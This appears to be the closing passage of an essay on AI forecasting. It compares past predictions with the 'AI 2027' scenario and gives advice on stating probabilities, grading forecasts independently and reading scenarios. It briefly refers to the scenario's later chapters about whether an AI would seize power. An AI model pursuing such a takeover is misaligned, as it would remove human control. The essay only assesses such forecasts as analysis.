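A short-range forecast can be as hard as a long-range one if it covers as much technical change. Kurzweil's predictions for ten years ahead did better than his predictions for twenty, but when Collier asked Kokotajlo how much trust his 2021 success should earn for *AI 2027*, he answered that years may be the wrong unit. His 2021 essay covered five years and a few technical changes, from predicting text to working as an agent. *AI 2027* covers less time but includes new kinds of AI systems and an intelligence explosion. Its account of 2025 and 2026 is a short-range forecast, but the part set in late 2027 has much more in common with Vinge's essay.

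The direction of past errors is a poor guide to the direction of future ones. A forecaster who concluded from the 1970s that AI always takes longer than expected would have done badly on mathematics in 2026. It would also be wrong to conclude from 2026 that AI always arrives early, given SWE-bench, Moravec's robots and decades of earlier disappointments.

Several older lessons still apply, including that forecasts can agree because they share a source. Moravec, Vinge and Bostrom gave similar dates partly because they relied on the same calculation. In August, Kokotajlo found that three methods of forecasting automated coding gave almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three himself, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Three months later, the group changed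 its forecasts substantially in response to new evidence.

People and governments also remain harder to predict than machines. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a reason in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that changes in people and institutions, more than AI's abilities, will determine how soon it affects the rest of the world. They also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, which fits Naam's data.

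The small effects on employment and economic output so far support scenarios in which AI changes the economy slowly. The growth in AI revenue is harder to reconcile with them, since customers adopted AI faster than almost any forecaster expected. Perhaps revenue has grown faster than the wider economic effects because anyone can buy a subscription in a minute, while a hospital or a court may need years to change how it works.

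Their argument has less force inside an AI company, which can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts. Most of the important events in *AI 2027* happen inside such a company. AI could therefore improve very quickly in 2027 while daily life changes slowly, at least for a time. *AI 2027* and its critics disagree most about what would happen next, particularly whether a company with superhuman AI researchers would still need slow cooperation from the outside world.

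### Writing a scenario

Writers should state a probability for each important step and explain which steps depend on the same cause. De Garis never settled on how likely his war was, so if it doesn't happen, nobody will be able to tell how wrong he was. The 80 and 20 per cent forecasts on Planned Obsolescence were much easier to score.

Each forecast should record the current value of what it predicts and how uncertain that value is. Otherwise, a later correction to the starting value can look like slow progress, as happened with the measure of AI's help with research. Writers should also decide in advance how they will average the results, since reasonable methods gave *AI 2027* scores from 58 to 84 per cent in February. They should keep old predictions in the total, including embarrassing ones.

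A scenario that uses a benchmark should also use a measure of ordinary work, since Naam's comparison suggests that AI can look a hundred times more capable on one than on the other. It also helps to work out what each product would cost and who would pay for it. Doing so would have caught Kokotajlo's mistake about video games, and it might have helped Moravec see why companies would spend fortunes on training a single AI.

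Someone other than the forecaster should grade a scenario. Kurzweil scored his own predictions at 86 per cent, while outside volunteers scored them at 42 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves much more harshly and published their working, but they still had to choose which measures to count. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, which grades a 2024 forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, states what evidence would change its verdicts. Any grader can do the same, and doing so makes it harder to change the standard later.

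### Reading one

A scenario can describe the most likely outcome, the middle of the range or a fast case, and readers need to know which before they judge it. *AI 2027* did not predict a firm date for superintelligence, but some people judged it as if it had.

Accurate predictions in the scenario's opening chapters should raise a reader's trust in its ending only a little. The chapters on 2025 and 2026 largely extend existing trends, and some of what they say about 2025 was already true at publication. The later chapters depend on events that have never happened, so accurate predictions about revenue are very little evidence about whether an AI would seize power.

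One surprising report should change a forecast less than several independent ones would. METR's findings were important, but they concerned a single company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but he worried that some people had begun to expect superintelligence in 2027. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50 per cent.

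He also offered a useful test for anyone who has to act before the argument is settled. A plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Better computer security and more outside access to AI companies' data would be worth having either way.
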